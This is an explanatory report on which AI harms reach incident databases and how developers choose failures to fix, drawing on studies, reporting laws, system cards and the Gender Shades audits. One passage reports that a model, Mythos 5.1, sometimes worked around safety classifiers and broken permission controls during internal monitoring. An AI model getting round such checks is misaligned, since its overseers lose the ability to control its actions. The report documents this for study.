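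## Whose harms reach incident databases

Red teams miss some failures, which people encounter after a product's release. Outsiders learn about the resulting harms mostly from incident databases. A harm can be lost at many points before an editor records it, and this happens far more often to some groups' harms than to others'.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public database. One of its examples of a harm that rarely gets through is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. The table shows how such a case could fail at each filter.

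| Filter | What has to happen | How the credit case could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | Each applicant sees one refusal and no pattern |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The bank's letter doesn't mention a model |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The applicant throws the letter away |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | No applicant can afford a lawyer, and no journalist hears about it |
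| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper runs the story in a language that contributors don't search |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes a general pattern and no specific event |

A shocking reply from an American chatbot is much more likely to reach an incident database, because users share it, newspapers write about it in English, and the company confirms it in a statement.

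A harm's chance of entering the database is the product of its chances of passing each of the six filters. Suppose harms to group A have an 80% chance at every filter, while harms to group B have an 80% chance at two filters and a 40% chance at the other four. Then 26% of harms to A (0.8⁶) would enter the database, compared with 1.6% of harms to B (0.8² × 0.4⁴), a sixteenth of A's rate. If B suffered eight times as many harms as A, it would still have only half as many entries.

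Small disadvantages compound too. A group whose chance of passing each filter is 10% lower ends up with only 53% as many entries. Even if editors removed B's disadvantage at the capture stage by searching in its language, its harms would still enter the database only an eighth as often as A's.

These numbers are invented. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases multiply but don't estimate how large each one is. The real gap may be smaller, because a group whose harms are often lost at the early filters may do better at the later ones. For example, once a family has traced a death to a chatbot, journalists may be interested no matter where the death happened.

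### How two databases gather reports

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports, mostly news articles, which editors review. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to find stories in other languages.

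The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes groups of related articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories, so it doesn't need volunteers. It listed 9,218 incidents at that time, compared with 1,460 in the AI Incident Database.

The monitor may count the same harm twice, because its software processes articles in a rolling four-day window and a follow-up story a week later may become a second incident. It also lets through some articles about general trends, so its sixfold higher count doesn't mean it found six times as many harms. Automation makes the monitor less dependent on what a few contributors read, but it still misses harms that no news outlet covers.

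### Where the recorded incidents come from

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared incident databases using data from May 2024. The AI Incident Database had no field for an incident's country, so their country figures come from AIAAIC, another public database, which then had 905 entries. The last column below shows their figures divided by each country's approximate population.

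| Country | Entries | Share of all entries | Entries per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 424 | 46.9% | 125 |
| United Kingdom | 59 | 6.5% | 86 |
| China | 53 | 5.9% | 3.8 |
| India | 21 | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Canada | 18 | 2.0% | 44 |

The United States has more than 80 times as many entries per person as India. Some of this gap may be real, since Americans may have encountered more AI systems. The country field also covers where an incident originated, so an American product that fails abroad may count as American. But these reasons probably don't explain the whole difference.

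Few people decide what enters the AI Incident Database. Agarwal and Nene found that four named individuals had submitted about half of its incidents, and that The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times had supplied the most articles. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 of the database's incidents and described its sources as almost exclusively English-language media.

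Richards and colleagues also found that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the articles about one incident. One such contributor told them that they stopped when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of public concern. Richards and colleagues suspect that the many entries about police technology, including seven about the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, may partly reflect what a small team of editors chose to submit. This dependence on individuals can also help a neglected group if one of them takes an interest in it.

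Searching English-language newspapers in more countries would help only if those papers covered local harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned negative effects of AI. About half covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. Only 14% covered cognitive risks, which include harm to mental health, and 8% covered unsafe content, such as hate speech and sexual deepfakes.

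The order of priorities was similar in all six regions. This may be because people everywhere share worries, but Allaham and colleagues suggest that common news values and the technology industry's influence may also make English-language coverage more alike. Their sample can't settle the question, because it contains only free articles in English and none from Latin America. They also sorted the risks using a language model that was moderately accurate.

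The databases contain many harms to disadvantaged people. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, classed almost half of the incidents they examined from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as related to diversity and inclusion, most often because of race, gender or age discrimination. Richards and colleagues counted harm to vulnerable people in 34% of incidents, nearly as often as harm to users (35%). So disadvantage alone doesn't keep a group's harms out of the databases. A Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrest because of a facial recognition error lives in a country whose courts and newspapers already follow the subject, but a patient in Kano who follows bad advice from an AI system does not.

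### Children are counted but not heard

Children appear often in incident databases, but only through other people's accounts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 child-related incidents from the two databases and AIAAIC, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Every account came from a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

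These third parties often reported little about what the child went through. For 112 incidents, the reports didn't contain enough information to classify the harm to an individual child. Reports that did tended to describe harms that adults can easily see and that the law recognises. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what gets reported. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot may do serious damage without producing an event that a newspaper would cover.

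In one case, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates and shared them. The girls had never used the app, so its developer would not have learned of the harm by studying user satisfaction. Jiao and colleagues assigned each incident only one type of individual harm and classed this one as sexualisation. They therefore did not count it as emotional distress, although the girls may well have considered the distress the worst part.

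Asking the girls would help show how the images affected their lives and whether the school's response made things better or worse. But children's accounts would not replace those of adults. A teenager attached to a companion chatbot may not see the relationship as harmful, while a parent or teacher might.

### Why raw counts mislead

The number of entries about a group's harms depends on three things:

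recorded harms = exposure × harm rate × chance of recording

If entries about a chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it. Mengesha and colleagues separate the first two explanations by dividing total harm by estimated exposure.

One study examined conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It measured how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and the answer was very different depending on what was counted.

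| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Fully matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
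| Estimated conversations about self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

The large increase in the second row comes from how the database groups harms. Both entries from 2024 described individual suicides. Of the 12 entries from 2025, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three covered many people or chatbots. Two of those last three account for almost all of the increase. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that promoted suicide and other harms. OpenAI's count is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm, since a user who mentions suicide may get a good answer.

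For the last two rows, Mengesha and colleagues combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's own measurements of self-harm conversations. Dividing harmful conversations by exposure gives a rate of 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. So the typical conversation about self-harm seems to have become safer, although there were 1.6 million more harmful ones. From the database entries alone, chatbots would have appeared to be getting much more dangerous.

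Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% probability that exposure rose while the harm rate fell or stayed the same, with a 10% probability that the harm rate worsened and 32% for no clear classification. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, which became a riskier assumption as ChatGPT's share of use fell.

The fall in the average could also hide a rise in a small group's rate. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers separately. That would require exposure figures by age, which their sources did not provide.

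### When a group files no reports

Correcting for exposure can't recover harms that nobody recorded. If a database has no reports from Hausa speakers, their recorded harm rate is zero, however many of them use chatbots. The rule of three can't put an upper limit on their true rate, because it assumes that someone checked every case. If each harm had a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering the database, 500 harms would have a 61% chance of leaving no entry.

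Comparing a database's entries from two years can show whether harms to a group have increased, if reporting habits stay the same. A database that records 1% of a group's harms every year will still roughly show a doubling, provided it has enough entries. If it has no entries for the group in either year, the comparison can't reveal a change. If a charity starts helping people file reports, the number of entries will rise even if the number of harms doesn't.

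Epidemiologists sometimes estimate missing cases by comparing two lists. If one list has 100 cases, another has 80, and 40 are on both, the second list includes 40% of the cases on the first. If it also includes 40% of all cases, the total is 80 ÷ 0.4, or 200. This works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably use many of the same news stories, so the method would underestimate the total. It would also miss people whose harms had no chance of entering either database.

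Mengesha and colleagues recommend leaving the trend unclassified where even a rough estimate is impossible. For private or diffuse harms, they suggest using surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A survey can reach people who would never file a complaint, but those people can only report a problem if they know something went wrong. For example, the daughter in the Kano case would probably tell an interviewer that the chatbot had been helpful.

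### What companies have to report

Laws can make companies report harms that journalists never hear about. Three laws include such requirements for AI, but one has not yet taken effect and part of another depends on rules that the EU has postponed.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Formally since August 2026, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
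| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control | From January 2027 |

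The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider normally has at most 15 days to report an incident after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it, or ten days for a death. So someone still has to detect the harm and connect it to the system, and that person now usually works for a company with a reason not to find a connection.

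Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change that date. But it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until they take effect, companies will probably have little to report under Article 73. Systems already in use by those dates remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

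Once the rules apply, they could get some ordinary harms reported. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what financial firms would have to report. The credit-scoring case could therefore qualify if it happened in the EU and amounted to unlawful discrimination. The public might still never hear about it, because the Act doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

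None of these laws would require a report about the tuberculosis patient in Kano. He lives outside the EU, and one patient's relapse is far below the scale of harm the American laws cover. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. Many people in Europe and the United States are in a similar position. A blind user may keep getting instructions that depend on seeing the screen, or a teenager may spend every evening with a companion chatbot. Neither case is likely to count as a serious incident unless it leads to much worse harm.

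Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU banned AI systems for making such images from 2 December 2026, so the girls in Almendralejo would have more protection today. But the ban itself doesn't require anyone to report the images that people still make.

### Reports from the people affected

People could also report harms themselves. Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, but it relies on public sources, so a person whose case has had no coverage would first have to publish an account of it. California's SB 53 provides for reports from the public as well as developers, but only about critical incidents. Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act. Someone who got bad advice from a chatbot is unlikely to know whether that was a breach.

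Agarwal and Nene argue that voluntary databases give people too little reason to report incidents and that privacy concerns may deter them. They recommend laws that require or encourage reporting, and reporting systems that protect privacy. Privacy matters particularly for people who have reason to fear the authorities. A migrant whom a border system has wrongly flagged, for example, may not want to give a government office their name and address.

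Jiao and colleagues propose mandatory reports with extra details about children, such as the child's age band, where the system was used, and whether the child had used it or only appeared in its output. Researchers could then find cases like Almendralejo much more easily. But adults would probably still write these reports, so children's own accounts would be missing unless the form asked for them.

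A direct channel would help most at the later filters. In the earlier example, suppose group B is at a disadvantage in detection, attribution, disclosure and capture. A channel that removed the disadvantage in disclosure and capture would raise B's share of recorded harms from one sixteenth of A's to a quarter. The remaining gap would consist of harms that people didn't notice or didn't connect to AI. Nurses, teachers and relatives can sometimes recognise these harms, so a channel open only to users would miss their reports.

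The channel would also have to work in the languages people speak, and people would have to know about it. Its operators should therefore record how many people in each group they have told about it. Otherwise, they couldn't tell if reports from Kano rose only because a local radio station had mentioned the phone number.

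## How developers decide which failures to fix

Suppose a nurse in Kano phones such a channel, and her report about the tuberculosis answer reaches the company that made the model. Its staff already know about many other failures and can't work on all of them at once. Few developers publish how they choose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. It scores what developers publish about seven kinds of social impact and reports interviews with ten people who build, evaluate or govern models. One interviewee, who works on model design at a company, said that social impact evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

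That remark is about testing, but a company that won't pay to measure a failure is unlikely to pay to fix it.

### What moves a failure up the list

A company can decide in advance that some dangers are too severe to weigh against ordinary business. Many leading developers have published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, applies two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model met the lower threshold because it could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the higher one, which would require it to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

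A threshold like this doesn't depend on a complaint or a victim, and it protects people who have never used a chatbot. But it covers only the dangers on the list. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) reports that the frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. But NVIDIA's sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Under most of the others, a company would not have to act however many wrong answers its model gave in Hausa.

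Below the thresholds, staff can consider how often a failure happens, as OpenAI did when it started its mental-health work with relatively common emergencies. Usage logs help measure this, but they over-represent people who use the developer's product a lot. If half of the Hausa speakers who try a chatbot give up after a poor answer, the logs will contain fewer Hausa conversations, and the failure that drove them away will look rarer than it is.

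Logs are worst at showing harm to people other than the user, such as the girls in Almendralejo, because those people are not in the conversation to object. Suppose a chatbot writes an unfair summary of a job application for a recruiter. The recruiter notices nothing wrong, and the applicant never learns that a chatbot was involved.

Users' ratings and complaints add information that logs lack, but only about failures that users recognise, and users did not recognise the one in Kano. Complaints also overrepresent people who write the support desk's language and expect a reply.

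Press attention can quickly make a failure a higher priority. A university researcher told Reuel and colleagues that companies focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputations, which are less closely tied to bias and unequal performance. One likely reason is that a single screenshot can prove that a chatbot used a slur. A journalist trying to prove that it gives worse legal advice in Hausa has to ask many questions in two languages and find someone to judge the answers.

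Business customers have more influence because they can take their money elsewhere. They will use it to get failures fixed when those failures affect their own staff or clients, but less reliably when they affect the people the software is used on. A child welfare agency would soon complain about software that wasted its caseworkers' time, but it might take years to notice that the software misjudged foster children from one community. Legal duties can help people who aren't customers, though only within a law's territory. The reporting laws described earlier mostly concern much larger harms than one patient's relapse.

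The effort a repair takes also matters, because staff can make an easy one without deciding that it is important. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its own app, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of such requests. Someone can write an instruction like that in an afternoon, but people who use the model through another company's product may not benefit, because the instruction works only where that prompt is in use. Correcting the tuberculosis answer takes somebody who knows both Hausa and the treatment guidelines, and the correction may help only a small share of users.

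These criteria often favour the same people. The widely reported suicides of teenagers who had talked to chatbots were severe harms that embarrassed the companies and were hard for lawmakers to ignore. The Kano failure ranks high only on severity.

### How much developers publish

Reuel and colleagues compared *first-party evaluation*, testing by a model's own developer, with *third-party evaluation*, testing by anyone else. They collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released models, and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They scored how much each source reported about bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs and the working conditions of the people who label and moderate data.

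A report scored 0 if it said nothing specific about a subject and 1 for a vague statement, such as that the developer checks for bias. It scored 2 for a concrete result without enough detail about the method, and 3 if readers could properly understand or repeat the test.

First-party reports averaged 0.77 on bias and third-party reports 2.64, but the comparison exaggerates the difference in quality because a developer's report scored 0 if it didn't mention bias, while an outside researcher who didn't study bias had no report to score. Only 61 of the 186 release reports were specific enough about bias to score above 0, and the published quarterly averages imply that those 61 averaged about 2.1. So most of the gap comes from developers who said nothing about bias, and those who did discuss it usually gave some concrete result.

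The table combines the quarterly averages into longer periods, weighting each quarter by its number of releases. "Sensitive content" includes hate speech, violence and culturally offensive material.

| Period | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| January–June 2025 | 36 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
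| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.82 |

Reporting on bias fell by more than half between 2022 and early 2025. It then rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, the last quarter that Reuel and colleagues studied. That quarter had only 11 releases, so a few companies with thorough reports could have produced the rise. New companies that published very little may have contributed to the earlier decline, but some established companies also cut back. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, and only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

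The interviews suggest why. The model designer quoted above said bias wasn't a priority at the time and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay." An evaluation developer at another company said firms don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Others gave more practical reasons. One company evaluator said people know more about sensitive content than about the other subjects and find it easier to measure, and a non-profit employee mentioned a shortage of research staff.

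These views come from ten interviewees, of whom only five worked at companies and seven were in the United States. Reuel and colleagues recruited them through their own professional contacts and further introductions. The remark about politics therefore shows that at least one person in the industry saw bias work lose priority for political reasons, but it can't show how common this was.

Companies also differ in what they choose to report. These are average scores across each company's releases in the study:

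| Company | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Alibaba | 10 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

Mistral and Alibaba published almost nothing about bias but scored slightly higher than Google on unequal performance. That score includes tests in several languages, and a company that wants customers in many countries has a good reason to advertise its results on them. This fits the designer's remark about product adoption. It also means that commercial motives can sometimes help people whom safety tests neglect, if there are enough of them to form a market.

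Outside researchers fill some of the gaps, but they mostly study well-known models. Reuel and colleagues found that American models received the most third-party testing, followed by Chinese models. A community that relies on a small local model may therefore get little help from either its developer or outside researchers.

These scores don't measure whether a company fixed anything. A developer could earn a 3 for carefully documenting a serious bias it then left alone, while another could earn a 0 after privately finding and correcting the same bias. Developers can also publish results long after testing or release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published its own fairness results for the model a year and a half later. The decline in the scores is good evidence that developers told the public less about bias, but much weaker evidence that they tested less, and weaker still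 that their models became more biased.

### What one developer tests at every release

System cards are a more current record of what a company monitors. The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes several tests that concern particular groups of people.

| Tests | People whose harms they could reveal | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Children | Safeguards |
| Suicide, self-harm and disordered eating | People in a mental-health crisis or with an eating disorder | Safeguards |
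| BBQ | Groups that American stereotypes target | Safeguards |
| Political even-handedness and election integrity | People with different political views, and voters | Safeguards |
| GMMLU and MILU | Speakers of many languages, including Indian ones | Capabilities |

The headings show which subjects Anthropic tracks separately. Children and people in a mental-health crisis have their own safety tests, so staff can see at each release whether the model has become worse for them. No heading names older people, disabled users or a particular region. Other tests, such as a general test of harmful requests, may include these groups, but someone would have to look through the results to find a decline in how the model treats them.

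The named multilingual tests are in the capabilities section, next to coding and mathematics. GMMLU and MILU mainly consist of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They could reveal that a model answers medical questions less accurately in one language than in another, but not that it tells a patient to stop taking tablets. Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that "output quality varies by language." This is a known failure of a sort, but none of the card's headline safety thresholds limits this variation.

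Rare behaviour can get a lot of attention when the company considers it a sign of something dangerous. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls. Although these made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs and the model was trying to complete the user's task, Anthropic described them in the card's opening summary. That is reasonable if such behaviour could become catastrophic in a more capable model. A wrong medical answer in a language with few users may be just as rare in the company's traffic, but staff have no comparable category that would lead them to look for it.

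The list of tests changes slowly. Anthropic used the same headings for child safety, mental health, bias and elections in a card from June 2026. It released its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that follows their card section by section, again has a part on safeguards and harmlessness. Keeping the same tests lets staff compare models over time, but it also favors groups already on the list, because someone has to argue for adding another.

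### Harm to people in safety research

Developers take some of their tests, such as BBQ, from published research, so what researchers study affects what developers can easily measure. Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025, using a language model to classify the papers from titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

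| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 246 (11.3%) | 3,286 (77.8%) |
| Use automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |

A paper counted as mentioning harm if even one sentence in its abstract did. When a second language model checked a sample, its answers on this question matched the first model's for about 85% of papers. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

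The definitions explain part of this contrast. Silva and Oduro assigned research on social bias to ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They also didn't count a mention of catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people. A paper about preventing a pandemic that could kill millions might therefore be among the 89% of safety papers counted as mentioning no harm to people. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because it resembles the one in companies' frameworks, and they acknowledge that the definition itself places most research on race in ethics.

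A defender of the safety field could reply that the two fields divide the work. Cancer researchers seldom write about road accidents, but that doesn't mean they don't care about the victims. If ethics researchers already study discrimination, safety researchers may do more good by studying something else.

This is a fair defence of individual researchers, but the division sometimes leaves the harm done by safety measures to the other field. Silva and Oduro cite studies, framed as ethics research, which found that toxicity filters and other safety measures harm speakers of African American English. The people who build such filters could repair the damage, but they may never read these studies.

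The safety papers also contain less about catastrophe than the reply suggests. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about biological risks, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by models or methods for controlling them. Much of the rest, such as research on how models work internally, may still help prevent a catastrophe. The study also left out companies' own reports, which include many dangerous-capability tests.

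Two research fields can share the work equally and still have unequal influence on what companies fix, because most company frameworks require action on the dangers one field emphasises but not on those the other studies. This division of labour can protect everyone only if someone at the company is responsible for addressing the dangers each field studies.

### The case for putting catastrophes first

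Some people defend the unequal influence. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in 2023 that other problems would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the prospect of much smarter machines taking over "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination." Silva and Oduro quote both remarks to criticise them, but the argument behind them deserves to be stated in full.

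A company that prevents a global catastrophe protects people whom its tests have never included, without having to identify them. An engineered pandemic, for example, would reach Kano and would probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. Such a catastrophe could also be impossible to reverse, as extinction would be, whereas developers can correct a biased model next month, even though this doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. So even a small reduction in the risk may be worth more than a large improvement in everyday answers.

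Whether developers should work on preventing a rare catastrophe before fixing everyday failures depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Suppose a pandemic would kill 100 million people, and a safeguard lowers the chance of it by one in a million, saving 100 lives on average. The same money could pay for better medical answers in several African languages, which would save 60 lives. The safeguard should come first. But if it lowers the chance by only one in ten million, it saves ten lives on average, and the medical answers should come first. Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about such a risk.

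Silva and Oduro object to how the argument defines catastrophe. They argue that the accumulated damage of racism against Black people is catastrophic, and that the people who set the thresholds are defining the term around harms that would reach people like themselves. Whether or not they are right about those motives, a framework designed to identify one enormous event can miss a harm of similar size spread across millions of small incidents. If a chatbot's medical errors caused one extra death for every million users, there would be 1,000 deaths among a billion users, probably without any single incident large enough to attract attention.

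Even accepted in full, the severity argument doesn't justify leaving the tuberculosis answer wrong. Testing models for weapons knowledge requires biosecurity experts, while fixing the tuberculosis answer requires clinicians who write Hausa, such as those in Kano, so the two jobs compete for money more than for people. Companies also spend money on much less serious failures, such as an irritating tone or a badly formatted table. If staff ranked those by severity too, advice that could kill a patient and spread the disease to neighbours would come before nearly all of them.

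## What happened after a group was first measured

Developers rarely explain how they choose which harms to fix, so researchers can instead compare products before and after somebody first measured how well they worked for a particular group. If measurement leads to fixes, failures affecting that group should then decrease more than they do in similar products that nobody tested.

### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

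The best-known comparison of this kind concerns software that guesses from a portrait whether someone is a man or a woman. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini began the project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, after struggling with face detection systems. *Gender Shades*, which she published with Timnit Gebru in 2018, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++).

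Existing face datasets were a poor basis for the test, because some contained as few as 22.5% women or 5.4% darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from photographs of members of parliament in six countries, of whom 44.6% were women and 46.4% were darker-skinned. They wanted enough faces to calculate separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, rather than a sample that matched any product's customers.

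Buolamwini and Gebru ran the tests for *Gender Shades* in May 2017. They sent the paper to the three companies in December with the company names removed, then published it with the names in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

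| Company | Named in the 2018 paper | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions by then, IBM 66 days after receiving the paper and the other two after about six months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. The repairs don't seem to have made the named companies' products less accurate for other groups, since their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

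A developer's own measurement can also differ greatly from an outsider's. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, counting only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 16.97%.

The best evidence that the audit caused the repairs is that IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their new versions. The size of the improvement for darker-skinned women is weaker evidence, because they started with the highest error rates and almost any general improvement would have helped them most.

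Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had measured their products in 2017, so their error rates for darker-skinned women may have risen or fallen since then. They were also unusual choices. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit, so its staff already knew about the problem. They picked Amazon after learning that police were using its software. The comparison shows that large gaps remained at two companies the first paper hadn't named, but not how much of the other companies' progress came from being named.

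Both rounds also used the same photographs. The researchers had not given the benchmark to any company, but IBM's replication showed that their paper contained enough information to rebuild it. A developer could have tuned its software to portraits of politicians without improving it much for other people. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this risk and suggest repeating the test on a different balanced dataset.

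No one can continue the series now. IBM has stopped making face recognition and analysis software, and Microsoft decided to retire its gender classification feature. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer provides the benchmark, because European privacy law now protects many of the photographs.

### Later tests of face recognition

A product that guesses gender correctly can still mistake one person for another. Police and border agencies mostly use face recognition, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. It can fail to match two photos of one person (a false negative) or match photos of two different people (a false positive). In December 2019, NIST reported that most of the 189 algorithms it had tested worked better for some demographic groups than for others. Depending on the algorithm, the false-positive rate for Asian and African American faces was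 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces.

Better photographs would remove only some of these errors. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives often come from poor lighting or from a camera set at the wrong height. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and one possible cause is having too few faces from a group in the training data.

A difference in false-positive rates matters more when software searches many photographs. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people, and police compare a suspect's photo with those of 1,000 innocent people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 3%. If the suspect and the 1,000 others belong to a group with ten times the false-positive rate, the chance is about 26%.

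NIST now publishes the ratio between each algorithm's highest and lowest false-positive rates across groups defined by age, sex and region of birth, and last updated these figures in March 2025. Vendors use NIST's results in their advertising. In 2022, Idemia said its algorithm was more than twice as fair as the 20 most accurate rivals, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's latest test of searches through large photo collections. The trade site asmag repeated the company's claim to be in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives. Vendors naturally choose the most flattering figures, but they can make such claims only because NIST keeps testing rival products in the same way.

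Progress by the best vendors doesn't protect people from older software. In slides from 2026, NIST's Grother described broad and lasting gains in accuracy but listed the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking. Surveillance video showed that the suspect was not pregnant, so the police could have avoided the mistake by watching it, even with poor software.

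### Pulse oximeters: decades of evidence and a draft

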